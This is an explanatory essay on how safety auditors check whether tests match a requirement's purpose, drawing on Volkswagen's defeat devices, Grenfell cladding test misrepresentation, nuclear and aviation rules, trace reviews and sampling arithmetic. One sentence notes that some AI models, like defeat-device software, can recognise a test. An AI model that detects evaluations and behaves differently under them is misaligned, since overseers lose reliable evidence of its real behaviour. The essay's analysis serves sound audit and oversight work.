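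### Grenfell Tower

Volkswagen's software gave the testers a misleading measurement. A manufacturer can also mislead the people who rely on a test report but may never see the test itself.

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and 72 people died. The public inquiry found in its first report that the fire spread so quickly mainly because the tower was clad in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, which acted as fuel. Foam insulation behind the panels contributed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examines how the manufacturers tested and sold these products. It starts from the principle that the tests must be appropriate and that any claim about performance must be based on reliable information about the results.

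The Grenfell inquiry found that manufacturers had intentionally manipulated and misrepresented fire tests to mislead the market, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* quotes the inquiry on individual companies. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, "deliberately concealed from the market" the true extent of the danger. Celotex, which made insulation, embarked on a "dishonest scheme to mislead its customers and the wider market" because it wanted to sell insulation for high-rise buildings.

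The inquiry also criticised organisations that an auditor would normally rely on, including the Building Research Establishment and the British Board of Agrément, which test and certify building products. The NZ Herald reported that the inquiry's chairman said regulators had been "complicit" in letting manufacturers manipulate fire-test data. A certificate adds little evidence if the body that issued it accepted the manufacturer's account. An auditor would do better to ask for the full test records, including failed tests, and check that the tested specimen was the product on sale.

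### Optimising, exploiting and deceiving

Strengthening a car to do better in a crash test is optimisation. IIHS wanted manufacturers to do this, and the driver is better protected. An auditor has no complaint against the manufacturer, but should ask how much of the hazard the test represents and make sure this is clear from the rating. For example, "good for the driver" would have been a fair description of the RAV4.

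A manufacturer exploits a gap when it knows what a test leaves out and saves money there. This can be very hard to tell from honest optimisation, because a company that plans to reinforce the second side later builds the same car today as one that never intends to. Design dates and redesign plans would help an auditor tell them apart, since IIHS accepted one-sided reinforcement only as a stopgap. But if the rules cover only one side, the auditor can't fail the car, whatever the company intended. Someone has to change the test, and IIHS took five years to do that.

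Deception means giving the tester, or anyone who relies on the result, a false impression. The motive may be ordinary. Audi's 3.0-litre cars used less NOx-removing fluid on the road, which allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer service intervals. Engineers routinely make such trade-offs, but Audi's became a fraud because the cars used more fluid during tests and the company hid this from regulators.

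Once auditors suspect deception, they can no longer treat the manufacturer's documents and answers as independent evidence. They need products the manufacturer did not select and measurements it did not make. They may also need to secure records quickly. Around 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents as Volkswagen prepared to admit the deception, although the company later recovered many of them.

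### Why changing the conditions works

All of these practices depend on knowing the test conditions, so an auditor can look for them by changing a condition that should make little difference to the requirement's purpose and seeing whether the result changes. For example, the auditor can check whether a car protects the passenger as well as the driver, or whether its NOx emissions rise when the steering wheel is turned.

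Changing the test shows how far an optimised product's benefit extends. If the manufacturer has exploited a gap in the original test, the new one may check conditions within that gap. Software that recognises a test, as some AI models also can, may not find the cues it relies on. For building products, an auditor could buy the panels from an ordinary supplier and burn them in the arrangement builders use. The manufacturer could then neither prepare the specimen nor withhold the result.

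The auditor still has to choose the right test condition. The moderate overlap crash on the RAV4's passenger side revealed nothing, and neither would a drive along a flat motorway in one of the Volkswagens. Even when two results differ widely, the auditor can't identify the cause from the results alone. The crash results didn't show why Toyota had left one side weaker, and the road measurements didn't show that Volkswagen had written software to detect a test.

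### The cost of surprise

Manufacturers can reasonably object to a test they could not have prepared for. Fiat Chrysler did so after the West Virginia centre tested two of its diesels on the road, apparently for a law firm that was suing the company. In a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company complained that the centre would not discuss its methods, and it questioned comparing road results with a laboratory procedure. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but the third car's tenfold excess on hills shows that the objection has some merit.

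Road tests are also harder to repeat. In the laboratory, the second Volkswagen's results averaged 0.016 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On the long road trip they averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Much of that variation came from real changes in hills and traffic, which is a reason to test on roads, but it makes a single result difficult to interpret. The difficulty hardly matters when a car emits 35 times the limit, but it would matter a great deal for a car that emitted one and a half times the limit, or for a buyer comparing two cars to see which was cleaner.

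In its roof-strength test, IIHS chooses at random which side of the roof to press. Manufacturers have to prepare for both sides, while the procedure stays fixed, so the results remain comparable. Random selection only works for conditions that somebody has thought to list. For small overlap crashes, IIHS rates both sides, which requires a second crash for each model. To limit the extra testing, it accepts manufacturers' own passenger-side data and video for cars that already have a good driver-side rating, and runs occasional audit tests. This saves time but means trusting the manufacturers again, so the reliability of the ratings depends heavily on how often IIHS runs those audits and whether anyone can predict which cars it will pick.

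EPA kept the standard drive cycles and added unannounced tests to investigate possible defeat devices. It warned that certification might take longer. Using the tests to investigate seems fairer than failing a car on one surprise result, because the manufacturer can explain a bad figure and the regulator can test the explanation. CARB went further and said it would use enhanced procedures to determine whether diesel cars complied with their certified emission levels.

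European regulators were already preparing to add road tests to the approval rules for new cars. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using data mostly from members of the working group drafting the change. Once the rules include a road test, manufacturers can design cars to pass it, but those cars have to pass while driving on a road.

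## Why does the wording not settle what must be tested?

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who knew what the emissions limits were for and cheated anyway, workers at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania defeated the purpose of a rule in the early 1990s because they misunderstood it. *Fission Stories #75* (Lochbaum, 2012) describes a plant procedure that prohibited applying a certain coating to equipment inside the reactor containment building. During a refuelling outage, workers carried a component out of the building, coated it, carried it back in and reinstalled it. In an accident, the coating could have given off large amounts of hydrogen. The plant's engineers wanted to keep the coating out of the building, but the rule they had written only restricted where people applied it. Someone caught the mistake in time.

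An auditor who compared the workers' actions with the procedure would have found full compliance. A better rule, such as one banning the coating from the building, would have worked here. But careful drafting can't remove the problem entirely, for reasons that philosophers of law have explained well.

### Rules and their reasons

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) summarises the account of rules in Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*. A rule applies to a whole class of cases, which its author picks because they usually matter to the rule's purpose. For example, a restaurant might put up a "No dogs allowed" sign to stop animals from bothering its customers. In Schauer's terms, this rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it doesn't keep out a bear or a pig.

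The Susquehanna rule was both too narrow and too broad. It did not cover the component that workers coated outside the building and brought back in. It would also have barred them from coating a spare part inside the building during the outage and removing it before the reactor restarted, which would probably have been harmless.

A more careful author can write the rule to cover bears and exempt guide dogs. But Schauer argues that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fit it badly in a situation that nobody could have imagined at the time. He calls this "open texture".

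One alternative to a rule is to tell people to pursue its purpose directly. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket only drivers going faster than 55 miles an hour with one who is told to "ensure safe driving". The second officer can let off a careful driver who speeds on an empty road, but has far more power over other drivers. For Schauer, something is a rule only to the extent that people follow it even when the result doesn't serve its purpose. If they abandon it whenever that happens, it is a rule of thumb. According to DeCew, who reviewed the book, Schauer doesn't consider a rule defective merely because it covers too much or too little. A case where the rule gives the wrong result raises the question of whether to keep or revise it.

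### Five kinds of gap

A safety requirement is a rule in this sense. A test procedure generalises further, because a few test cases have to represent every situation the requirement covers. The table lists five ways a test can match a requirement's wording but miss its purpose, with an invented requirement for each.

| Source of the gap | Requirement | A test that fits the words | What the test misses |
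| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unstated operating conditions | "The brakes shall stop the train within 800 metres" | an empty train on dry rails | a full train on wet leaves |
| "or" and "all" read loosely | "All emergency lights shall work on battery or generator power" | each light in turn, on the generator | all the lights at once, on the battery |
| a measurable stand-in | "A second engineer shall review every software requirement" | a check for signed review sheets | dangerous mistakes that the reviewer overlooked |
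| an undefined adjective | "The alarm shall be clearly audible" | a tester listening in a quiet room | an operator with ear protection beside a running pump |
| unforeseen technology | "The program shall contain no backward branches" | a search of the source code | confusing program flow in a language that hides its branches |

Real standards contain similar gaps. *Lessons Learned and Gaps in Standards Related to Controlling Catastrophic Hazards* (Hurlbert and Albright, 2025) presents a draft NASA standard for propulsion systems on crewed spacecraft and describes weaknesses in existing standards. One existing standard requires projects only to consider acceptance tests at the lowest and highest temperatures they predict, so a project could consider the tests, decide against them and still comply. The draft standard requires projects to run these tests.

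Another existing standard, on measuring leaks, offers several methods but "only says pick one". The draft calls for measuring leakage both across the whole system and locally, plus a real-time leak check on the spacecraft. A single method would give incomplete information, because a small total doesn't show which joint is leaking, and finding one joint tight doesn't show that the others are.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that no requirement in DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether it is correct. The requirements instead cover stand-ins that an assessor can check, such as whether developers reviewed the software requirements and how much of the program's structure the tests exercised. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, which suggests that these stand-ins may work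 well. But Graydon and Holloway don't accept the record as proof, since the software might be safe because its developers are careful, not because they follow the standard.

An author can sometimes make a vague word precise by defining it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a set of security rules for organisations that handle payment cards, does this for time intervals. A task due every three months must happen at least four times a year, no more than 90 to 92 days apart, so a company can't do all four in December. Few safety terms are as easy to define. Engineers still dispute what counts as a "decision" in aviation software rules, and AI rules leave several important terms open to interpretation.

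The rule against most backward branches, which send a program back to an earlier instruction, is based on an example from Graydon and Holloway. It might have prevented some mistakes when programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out each machine instruction. The rule doesn't apply to software in most modern languages, but people still need to be able to follow a program's flow.

### The case for the letter

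These gaps give auditors a reason to follow a requirement's purpose, but there are also reasons to keep to its wording. A company needs to know before an inspection what will count as a pass, and two companies with the same equipment should get the same verdict. Companies could also use "we met the intent" as an excuse for not doing the work.

In a report on Fort St. Vrain, a nuclear plant in Colorado, the NRC (1982) applied a requirement's purpose in one place and its wording in another. Its inspectors had an unresolved question about instrument calibration records kept on the turbine deck. They closed it because the plant had started sending copies of the safety-related records to its records store and updating them after every calibration, "thereby meeting the intent" of an industry standard. The purpose was presumably to stop one fire from destroying the only copy. But the inspectors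 did not record that purpose or how the arrangement compared with the standard's wording, so a later auditor would have trouble checking their judgement.

The inspectors were stricter about a test of the steel tendons that hold the reactor's concrete vessel in compression. Technicians were pulling on three tendons with a jack to check the gauges that measure the tendons' load. They left out signatures and readings, and did not raise the pressure as the procedure prescribed. The inspectors cited these lapses as a violation because the plant's licence required it to follow its procedures.

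The procedure itself had more serious faults. It included the force limit for tendons with 169 wires but left out the limit for tendons with 152 wires, which is lower, and two of the tendons under test had 152. It also omitted a test of the control-room alarm that monitors the load on the tendons. The inspectors classed both omissions as an open item for the plant to address when it rewrote the procedure. The technicians had not overstressed any tendons, but the highest jack pressure was within about 3% of the missing limit.

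Treating a missing signature more severely than a missing force limit seems backwards, since only the missing limit could have led someone to damage a tendon. But it was fair to the plant in one respect, because the plant had clear notice that it must follow its procedures, while the inspectors traced the alarm only to explanatory documents. The open item let them press for a better procedure without punishing the plant for a duty the requirement had not clearly imposed.

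The argument from equal treatment has less direct evidence. Graydon and Holloway note that developers can usually meet the spirit of a software requirement in any appropriate way, and that anecdotes about lenient assessors suggest people apply the standards differently. Anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, but a developer who gets a strict assessor has good reason to resent the inconsistency.

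The risk of excuses is easier to document. The payment-card standard lets a company use an alternative, called a compensating control, if a documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement, such as an old server that can't run the required software. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, version 4.0 clarified that companies can't use compensating controls to make up for a task they failed to do in the past, such as a scan that somebody forgot to run.

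If unexpected disruptions prevent inspectors from finishing some procedures on time, the NRC can still conclude that it met the intent of its main inspection programme, as long as they miss no more than 16 of roughly 3,100 procedures a year. Because of this limit, a manager can't claim to have met the intent in a year when inspectors skipped a tenth of their work.

Schauer thinks people often overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability, and he puts more weight on who gets to decide. That seems right for testing, because a manufacturer that can declare that a cheaper test meets the intent has taken over part of the regulator's job. The NRC guards against this in its guidance on technical specifications, the operating rules in a plant's licence. A licensee may write interpretations for its own use, but the NRC warns that they have no legal authority and must never change a requirement's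 wording, meaning or intent. A licensee that wants its reading officially recognised can apply to amend the licence or add a clarification to the Bases, the rationales published with the rules.

### Auditors have to interpret anyway

Even if everyone insists on the letter of a requirement, somebody still has to decide what it means. Schauer's first police officer only has to measure a car's speed, but an inspector with a requirement for a "clearly audible" alarm has to decide where the listener stands and what else is running. The NRC's warning also covers a requirement's meaning and intent, which nobody can determine from the words alone.

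Sometimes a requirement cannot be tested literally. The Overarching Properties, which include the Intent property and are a proposed basis for approving aircraft equipment, require a product to work correctly under "all known" normal and abnormal conditions. No test programme could cover every combination of those conditions. Holloway warns against dismissing any condition that seems very unlikely, but also against demanding every condition that someone can imagine. The working group chose not to add a phrase such as "reasonably expected to occur", because history suggests that underestimating the range of conditions is the greater danger. It relied on established practice and common sense, rather than the wording, to set the limits.

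Following the purpose is also difficult, because each purpose can serve a further one. The Susquehanna engineers wanted to keep the coating out of the building so that it couldn't produce hydrogen, and they wanted to prevent hydrogen so that an accident wouldn't get worse. If auditors could appeal to any of these purposes, a plant could argue for allowing the coating because it has other protection against hydrogen. The argument might be correct, but an auditor judging it would be redesigning the plant's safety measures instead of checking a rule. Schauer makes the general point that someone can look past a rule to its immediate reason without reopening every deeper reason. In an audit, this works only if people agree which reason counts, and it helps if they wrote it down before the dispute.

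It also matters whether an auditor departs from the wording to excuse a company or to demand more of it. Schauer says that admitting a guide dog despite the no-dogs sign seems to claim less authority than using the sign to exclude a bear. By analogy, an auditor who waives a requirement would claim less authority than one who demands an extra test. But Schauer adds that this depends on which kind of mistake is worse. In safety work, an unnecessary test wastes time and money, while a mistaken waiver can leave people exposed to the hazard. Auditors should therefore be fairly free to use a requirement's purpose to ask for more testing, but much more cautious about using it to excuse a failure. Asking for a test is also milder than failing a company for not having run it, which partly answers the objection about fair notice.

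### Putting the purpose on record

Lochbaum thinks that giving a reason in the Susquehanna procedure would have helped the workers follow both its letter and its spirit. But he also notes that explanations can turn a four-page procedure into a ninety-page one that is hard to use. Some industries record the purpose separately or in a marked field beside the requirement. What an auditor can do with these records varies a good deal.

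The nuclear Bases are mainly useful for finding gaps. The Fort St. Vrain inspectors could cite one that supported including the missing alarm test, but they did not treat the omission as a violation. An auditor should also check who wrote a passage in the Bases and when it was added. A plant can add some clarifications without applying for a licence amendment if they raise no safety question that the NRC has yet to review, so the company under inspection may have written the statement of purpose that the inspector is relying on.

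NASA's draft propulsion standard links requirements to past accidents. Hurlbert and Albright want each rationale to include the lessons that explain why the requirement matters. One requirement is to evaluate the hazards of vented or leaking propellant, and beside it they describe two accidents. On Apollo 15, raw fuel from the thrusters burned and damaged a riser, part of the parachute rigging. On another flight, the crew breathed toxic propellant vapour, which left the pilot unconscious. An auditor who knows about these accidents can ask where the propellant goes while the parachutes are out, or when outside air enters the cabin, which the word "evaluate" alone wouldn't prompt them to ask.

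The draft also allows a different design if it meets a requirement's intent, but the project must verify the alternative by test or inspection. Accident stories, though, describe only hazards that people have already encountered. Graydon and Holloway warn that addressing known mistakes may not make a system safe when the application or the technology is new.

The payment-card standard gives the assessor more authority to act on a written purpose. Most of its requirements come with a stated objective and test procedures. The assessor uses those procedures if a company follows the requirement as written, but must devise tests to suit the company's design if it meets the objective in its own way. In that case, the company must also document a risk analysis, and its solution must provide at least as much security as the original requirement. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes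 New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* bars assessors from assessing a security measure they helped design or install.

This authority has limits. The flexible route lets a company depart from a requirement's wording to meet its objective, but several requirements have no stated objective, so companies can't use the route for them. For a company that follows the ordinary route, the objective is only guidance and doesn't replace the requirement. If that company satisfies the wording but misses the objective, the assessor seems to have little basis for failing it.

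A written purpose may also be too vague to test against. ISO 26262, a standard for electronics in cars, offers guidance to "help avoid" risk, but Graydon and Holloway question what that means because it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. They also found standards whose stated aims don't match their contents. A document may also explain one instruction but not the next, as happened with Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors.

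The Overarching Properties address this more directly by requiring the applicant to demonstrate Intent as well as Correctness. An auditor could therefore reject a product whose requirements were wrong, even if it passed every test. The working group first tried to write criteria for judging this, but case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so it turned to written arguments. In these, the applicant explains why the evidence is good enough and the auditor looks for weaknesses. According to *From Skepticism to Understanding*, applicants with new kinds of technology would have to justify their safety objectives as well as the work they did to meet them.

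That paper reviews a case study of a neural network that monitors the condition of an aircraft battery. The network's developers couldn't fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because they weren't sure their data represented real conditions. A test score alone might not have revealed that doubt. They could still show Innocuity, which means that nothing beyond the specification has unacceptable effects. But judging such arguments takes training and experience, and Holloway thought in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether the approach would work in practice.

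Holloway also reports that sceptics have failed to find a product that has all three properties and still shouldn't fly, though he accepts that this proves nothing. The weak point may be the safety assessment. The record must include every need the assessment identifies, but the properties don't cover how engineers carry it out. If they overlook a hazard, the record can match everything they asked for and still omit that hazard. Boeing's assessment of MCAS wrongly assumed that airline pilots would react within a few seconds, and a record that matched the assessment exactly would have contained the same mistake.

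## How do auditors trace a requirement to its test procedure?

An auditor can use a trace review to find out whether a test checks a requirement's purpose. The auditor follows the requirement through the project's documents to the test, then traces the test back to the requirement. The review depends on the project's traceability links, but these show only that somebody connected two items, not whether the test is useful.

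The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) is an order that tells FAA engineers and delegates how to review aircraft software. It describes a trace from the requirements for the whole system through the software requirements, design, source code and object code (the machine instructions that the aircraft's computer runs) to the test cases, procedures and results. On Mars Polar Lander, the trace failed at the first step, between the system requirements and the software specification.

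### Following one requirement

Thrust reversers turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If one opened in flight, the pilots could lose control. In an invented example, the requirement is that "The software shall keep the reversers locked unless the aircraft is on the ground." Each main landing gear leg has a switch that closes under the aircraft's weight, and the software uses the two switches to work out whether the aircraft has landed.

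The auditor first chooses which requirements to trace, based on where a bad test would do the most harm. The reverser requirement is a strong candidate. The project's traceability table doesn't help with this choice, since it may list a test for every requirement.

The auditor next works out the requirement's purpose from the rationale, if the project recorded one, and from the hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and how serious it would be. The requirement may cite an entry such as "Hazard 14", but the auditor still has to check whether meeting the requirement would prevent that hazard. Suppose the analysis calls for the reversers to stay locked in flight after any single failure. The requirement doesn't mention failures, so the auditor knows to check whether the tests include them.

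The auditor lists the conditions in which the requirement must hold before reading the tests, because anyone who reads the tests first can easily adopt the test writer's idea of which conditions matter. To make the list, the auditor can ask what might lead the software to treat a flying aircraft as one on the ground. For example, one switch might stick closed, the computer might restart in flight and assume "on the ground" until it has read the switches, or the aircraft might touch the runway and bounce back into the air.

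The auditor then reads the two test cases. In the first, both switches are open, the pilot selects reverse thrust and the reversers stay locked. In the second, both switches are closed and the reversers unlock. These cases check both sides of the word "unless", so they match the wording well. For each condition on the list, the auditor asks which test case would fail if the software handled that condition badly. Neither would fail for a stuck switch, because software that accepts one closed switch as proof of landing would pass both.

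The auditor next examines the procedure and its acceptance criterion. Suppose the tester must check that the cockpit display reads "REVERSERS LOCKED". The software under test produces that message, and may do so when it sends the lock command, before anything has moved. The auditor should ask whether the message could appear while a reverser was unlocked. A criterion based on the lock's position would be much stronger.

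The auditor then checks whether the recorded result, a signed sheet marked "pass", applies to the product that people will use. If the test ran on version 4.1 of the software and the aircraft will fly with version 4.3, somebody needs to explain why the changes don't matter. The auditor also looks for repeated steps, altered limits and failures that someone explained away. NASA's *Software Testing Activity Overview* says a project manager must "evaluate test results and record the evaluation", in addition to having the tests run.

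Finally, the auditor works backwards from tests and code to look for the requirements behind them. Suppose a test covers a command that mechanics use to open the reversers in the hangar, and the test isn't linked to any requirement. The auditor asks what else the command can do and learns that it works regardless of what the landing gear switches show. An auditor working forwards from the reverser requirement would not have found the command, because the requirement's author didn't know it existed.

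A backward trace can also expose tests that programmers wrote by looking at the code. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, defines a test case as something developed for an objective, "such as to exercise a particular program path". Some companies worried that this seemed to permit tests based on the code's structure. In a discussion paper published by EUROCAE, a European organisation that develops aviation standards, the software experts replied that developers should base test cases on requirements at every level of criticality. With code-based tests, a programmer who finds that the code unlocks the reversers when one switch closes may write a test that expects this. The test will pass, and someone can link it to the reverser requirement afterwards.

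### The FAA's verification review

Until 2017, the FAA's order divided software reviews into four "stages of involvement", covering planning, development, verification and final certification. Stage 3, the verification review, was the closest to the trace just described. The FAA recommended holding it when a representative part of the verification and testing data, typically at least half, was complete. By then, the developer was supposed to have documented, reviewed and run the test cases and procedures, and to have the test environment under control. Reviewers could see these documents along with the requirements, design, code, results and problem reports.

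Holding the review halfway through made sense because a developer could still change a poor approach to testing, but the other half of the tests might not exist yet. Although the developer had to make all the data available at the final review, the order's list of documents "of special interest" included the test results but not the test cases and procedures. A reviewer who followed the list could therefore approve a late test without reading how it worked.

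The FAA described the purpose of verification as confirming that "the software product specified is the software product built", which means checking that the software conforms to its specification. The same passage also called for evidence that the product "is the intended product", which sounds closer to the requirement's purpose. But the criteria for judging this were the objectives of DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Those objectives include test coverage of the requirements and of the code's structure.

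The staffing rule did more to make reviewers consider the hazard. It required at least one member of the review team to be familiar with the system safety assessment and the system requirements. That person could have pointed out that the reversers must stay locked after a single failure. A team of software specialists might have had no reason to look beyond the software requirement, which the two test cases appear to satisfy.

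The order also distinguished a "finding", a failure to show compliance with an objective of the standard, from an "observation", a possible improvement that the developer didn't have to make before approval. An auditor who thought the reverser tests were too weak had to tie the complaint to an objective. The objective on covering requirements with tests might apply, but the developer could reply that both tests cite the requirement and pass. If the auditor lost that argument, the complaint became an observation and the FAA could approve the software with the tests unchanged.

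For each finding or observation, reviewers had to record which version of which document they had read, how they had reached their conclusion and how it related to the standard, so that someone could reconstruct the reasoning later. This is good practice for any trace review. When the Fort St. Vrain inspectors accepted an arrangement as "meeting the intent" of a standard, they left no such explanation.

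### The published questions

In 1998 the FAA issued a "job aid", a set of activities and questions for software reviewers. The *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004), a draft that isn't FAA policy, adds questions in the same format for object-oriented programs. Programmers build these programs from "classes", which describe kinds of objects and what they can do. One class can inherit operations from another and replace some of them with its own versions.

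Most of the questions on traceability and testing are about whether the developer has done something. For example, reviewers should find out whether the tests cover both the high-level requirements and the more detailed ones that programmers work from, and a developer with two reverser tests could answer yes.

Other questions are harder to answer with a completed checklist, such as how developers decided which tests to repeat when one class inherits from another. Suppose developers have thoroughly tested the "release" operation of a class called "lock". The class "reverser lock" inherits from "lock" but has its own version of "release". A traceability table may link the requirement to the test of the original version, although the aircraft runs the new one. To notice this, a reviewer has to read the code for both versions and work out which one the test exercised.

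The handbook also includes a question about whether the developer's traceability approach reveals unintended functions, such as the mechanics' command, and derived requirements, which developers add during design and which don't come directly from a higher-level requirement. For projects that describe their software in a modelling language, the handbook includes a planning review question about how the description of the software's functions relates to the safety assessment. Of all these questions, this one addresses the hazard most directly. The planning review happens before anyone has written the tests, so a reviewer would have to ask the question again once the tests exist.

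### What the FAA removed

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted the pages on the four stages "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews", along with the evaluation criteria, the make-up of the review team and the instructions on recording results. It also deleted the chapter on deciding how closely to supervise a project, to align the order with the FAA's policy on risk, but kept the worksheets as examples in an appendix.

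The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the whole order. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, lists this version as active. The certification authority may still review a developer's work, on site or from a desk, or delegate the task. The scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on the software's criticality, the novelty of the design, the applicant's experience and other factors. Sampling remains "the primary means" of assessing compliance, and the first example is still the trace from system requirements to test results.

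A small change to the order in 2018 left auditors with less text to cite when they want to see the hazard analysis. Earlier versions gave a second example of sampling, which was to review the analyses behind the system's safety classification, the software's criticality level or its compliance with the standard. The current version mentions only compliance. Reviewers may still look at the safety analyses, and the criticality level still influences how much they review.

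The order also covers conformity inspections, which partly address the problem of recorded results. They apply to system tests that an applicant runs under an FAA-approved plan to show compliance with the regulations. An inspector checks that the software came from the controlled library, that staff followed the loading instructions and that the test set-up matches the plan. These checks would catch a test run on version 4.1 when the approved version was 4.3, but not a missing test of a stuck switch.

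The industry still uses the old stages. Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for verifying aviation software, describes stage 3 as a review to conduct with the certification authority. Rapita says developers sometimes submit the verification results, which typically include traceability and coverage data, but are not expected to submit the document containing the test cases and procedures. An auditor who reviews only the submitted documents may therefore see that every requirement has a test without seeing any of the tests.

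More flexibility could improve reviews, since four fixed stages won't suit every project. A short review of the reverser tests by someone who understands the hazard would be more useful than four reviews of document numbers. But the old order put someone with that understanding on the team, while the new one lets whoever plans the review decide whether to include such a person.

### When requirements change

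A trace that was adequate last year may not be adequate now, so a project needs both two-way traceability and up-to-date test plans and procedures. NASA's software handbook lists these as separate requirements.

Suppose the engineers worry about bounced landings and change the reverser requirement so that the software must wait until both switches have stayed closed for two seconds. In the existing test, the tester closes the switches, waits a minute and selects reverse thrust. The reversers unlock as they should, but they would also unlock if the programmers had forgotten to add the delay, because the tester never selects reverse thrust within the first two seconds. The traceability table still links the requirement to this test, and the test still passes, but it doesn't check the delay.

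The auditor should check when the requirement last changed and when someone last reviewed the test, then ask which input in the test would expose the old behaviour. If the requirement changed after that review and nobody can name such an input, the test needs work. Adding a new test for the changed behaviour wouldn't be enough, because the change might have affected something else. NASA's handbook gives this risk as one reason for testing against requirements. It also cites Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999, as an example of a failure to verify key requirements for software that converted units.

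NASA requires projects to test software "against its requirements", which means the requirements as written. Tracing has the same limit in health care software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its guidance that software verification and validation checks whether the software requirements trace to the system requirements, not whether the system requirements are correct. If the system requirement for the reversers overlooked single failures, every document below it could still agree with it.

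### What the NRC's inspectors compare

The NRC's 2026 instructions for its plant inspectors put more emphasis on what equipment must do in an accident, since inspectors check how closely test conditions match accident conditions.

NRC inspectors have an advantage because they mostly deal with physical equipment, and engineers have already analysed in detail what that equipment has to do in an accident. But the inspectors have only a few hours for each sample, so they can't redo that analysis and have to trust that it describes the right accident.

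The table sorts the main questions by what a "yes" would establish.

| Question for the reviewer | Where it comes from | What a "yes" establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the tests cover the software requirements? | FAA verification review | conformity to the wording |
| Does someone on the team know the safety assessment? | FAA, until 2017 | that the team could judge the safety function |
| Does tracing reveal unintended functions? | *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* | that someone can check them for hazards |
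| Did the project test the software against its requirements? | NASA | conformity to the wording |
| Do several tests together cover the whole requirement? | NRC | conformity to the wording, read in full |
| Are test conditions close to accident conditions? | NRC | evidence about the safety function |

Questions about wording are still worth asking because they are quick and two auditors will usually agree on the answers. Auditors can also use them to find requirements that have no test, which is a serious gap. But an auditor with only an afternoon should spend most of it on the last row.

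### How many requirements to trace

The full trace of the reverser requirement involves a hazard analysis, several specifications, code, two test cases and a results sheet. Few auditors have time to trace every requirement this fully, so most have to sample.

Suppose a project has 200 requirements and 10 of them have inadequate tests. An auditor picks 20 requirements at random. The chance that the first has an adequate test is 190 in 200. If it does, the chance for the second is 189 in 199, and so on for all 20:

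(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (171/181) ≈ 0.34

The auditor therefore has about a 34% chance of seeing none of the ten. To bring that below 5%, the auditor would have to trace 51 requirements, a quarter of the project.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that the remaining tests are adequate. Even if 26 of the 200 requirements had inadequate tests, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every inadequate test in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding none of the original ten rises from 34% to about 60%. Reading the sampled tests more carefully can therefore help auditors find inadequate tests as much as reading more of them.

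Random sampling also gives every requirement equal weight. If only one of the ten inadequate tests concerns the reversers, a random sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. An auditor who selects tests according to the hazards involved would include it straight away.

Suppose 30 of the 200 requirements guard against the most serious hazards, and four of the ten inadequate tests are among them. A random sample of 20 from the whole project would miss all four about 65% of the time. If the auditor draws the 20 from those 30 requirements, the chance of missing all four is below 1%. The main argument for sampling by hazard is that it makes auditors much more likely to find the inadequate tests that could lead to a death, even if it doesn't find more inadequate tests overall.

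A sample chosen by hazard isn't representative, although the FAA defines a sample as a "representative set" that a reviewer uses to judge the compliance of all the data. If all 20 tests are good, the auditor has learned a lot about the serious hazards but very little about the other 170 requirements.

The method also depends on the hazard analysis. Boeing classified unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", so an auditor who examined only the catastrophic hazards could have skipped it. Choosing a few of the other requirements at random reduces this risk slightly. In the example, the auditor could take 16 requirements from the hazardous 30 and 4 from the rest, and the chance of missing all four serious gaps would still be only about 4%. The auditor would rarely find anything in the 4 from the rest, but the developer couldn't be sure which tests the auditor would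 ignore.

Under the 2011 order, the FAA gave developers at least four weeks' written notice of a review, with a list of the objectives it would assess. This notice seems reasonable, since the people who wrote the tests need to be there to answer questions. Sending the list of sampled requirements as well would be less reasonable. The auditor can read the plans in advance and choose the requirements on arrival.

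Inadequate tests often have a common cause, such as one engineer's misunderstanding or a template that everybody copied. An auditor who finds that the reverser tests ignore stuck switches would next read the other tests that use the same switches, including any outside the sample.

### How much attention a project gets

An authority can decide how much to review before anyone draws a sample, as the FAA's old worksheets show. The reviewer starts with the software's level, which is one of four, from A (most critical) to D (least critical). For levels A to C, the reviewer then scores the project on 25 criteria, and a higher score means less FAA involvement. A level A project gets "high" involvement if its score is well below 130 and "medium" if it is well above.

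Of the 212 possible points in the FAA's scoring, 170 are for the experience, capability and record of the developer and of the delegates who review its work. The other 42 are for the system and its software, including their complexity and novelty.

Supervising experienced companies less is a sensible way to allocate scarce reviewers, since they probably make fewer ordinary mistakes. It is less convincing as protection against a test that misses a requirement's purpose. Such a test can come from an assumption that everyone in the company shares, and years of success may make people less likely to question that assumption. The FAA partly allowed for this by getting more involved when a project needed new policy, for example because of new technology.

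### Letting a language model read everything

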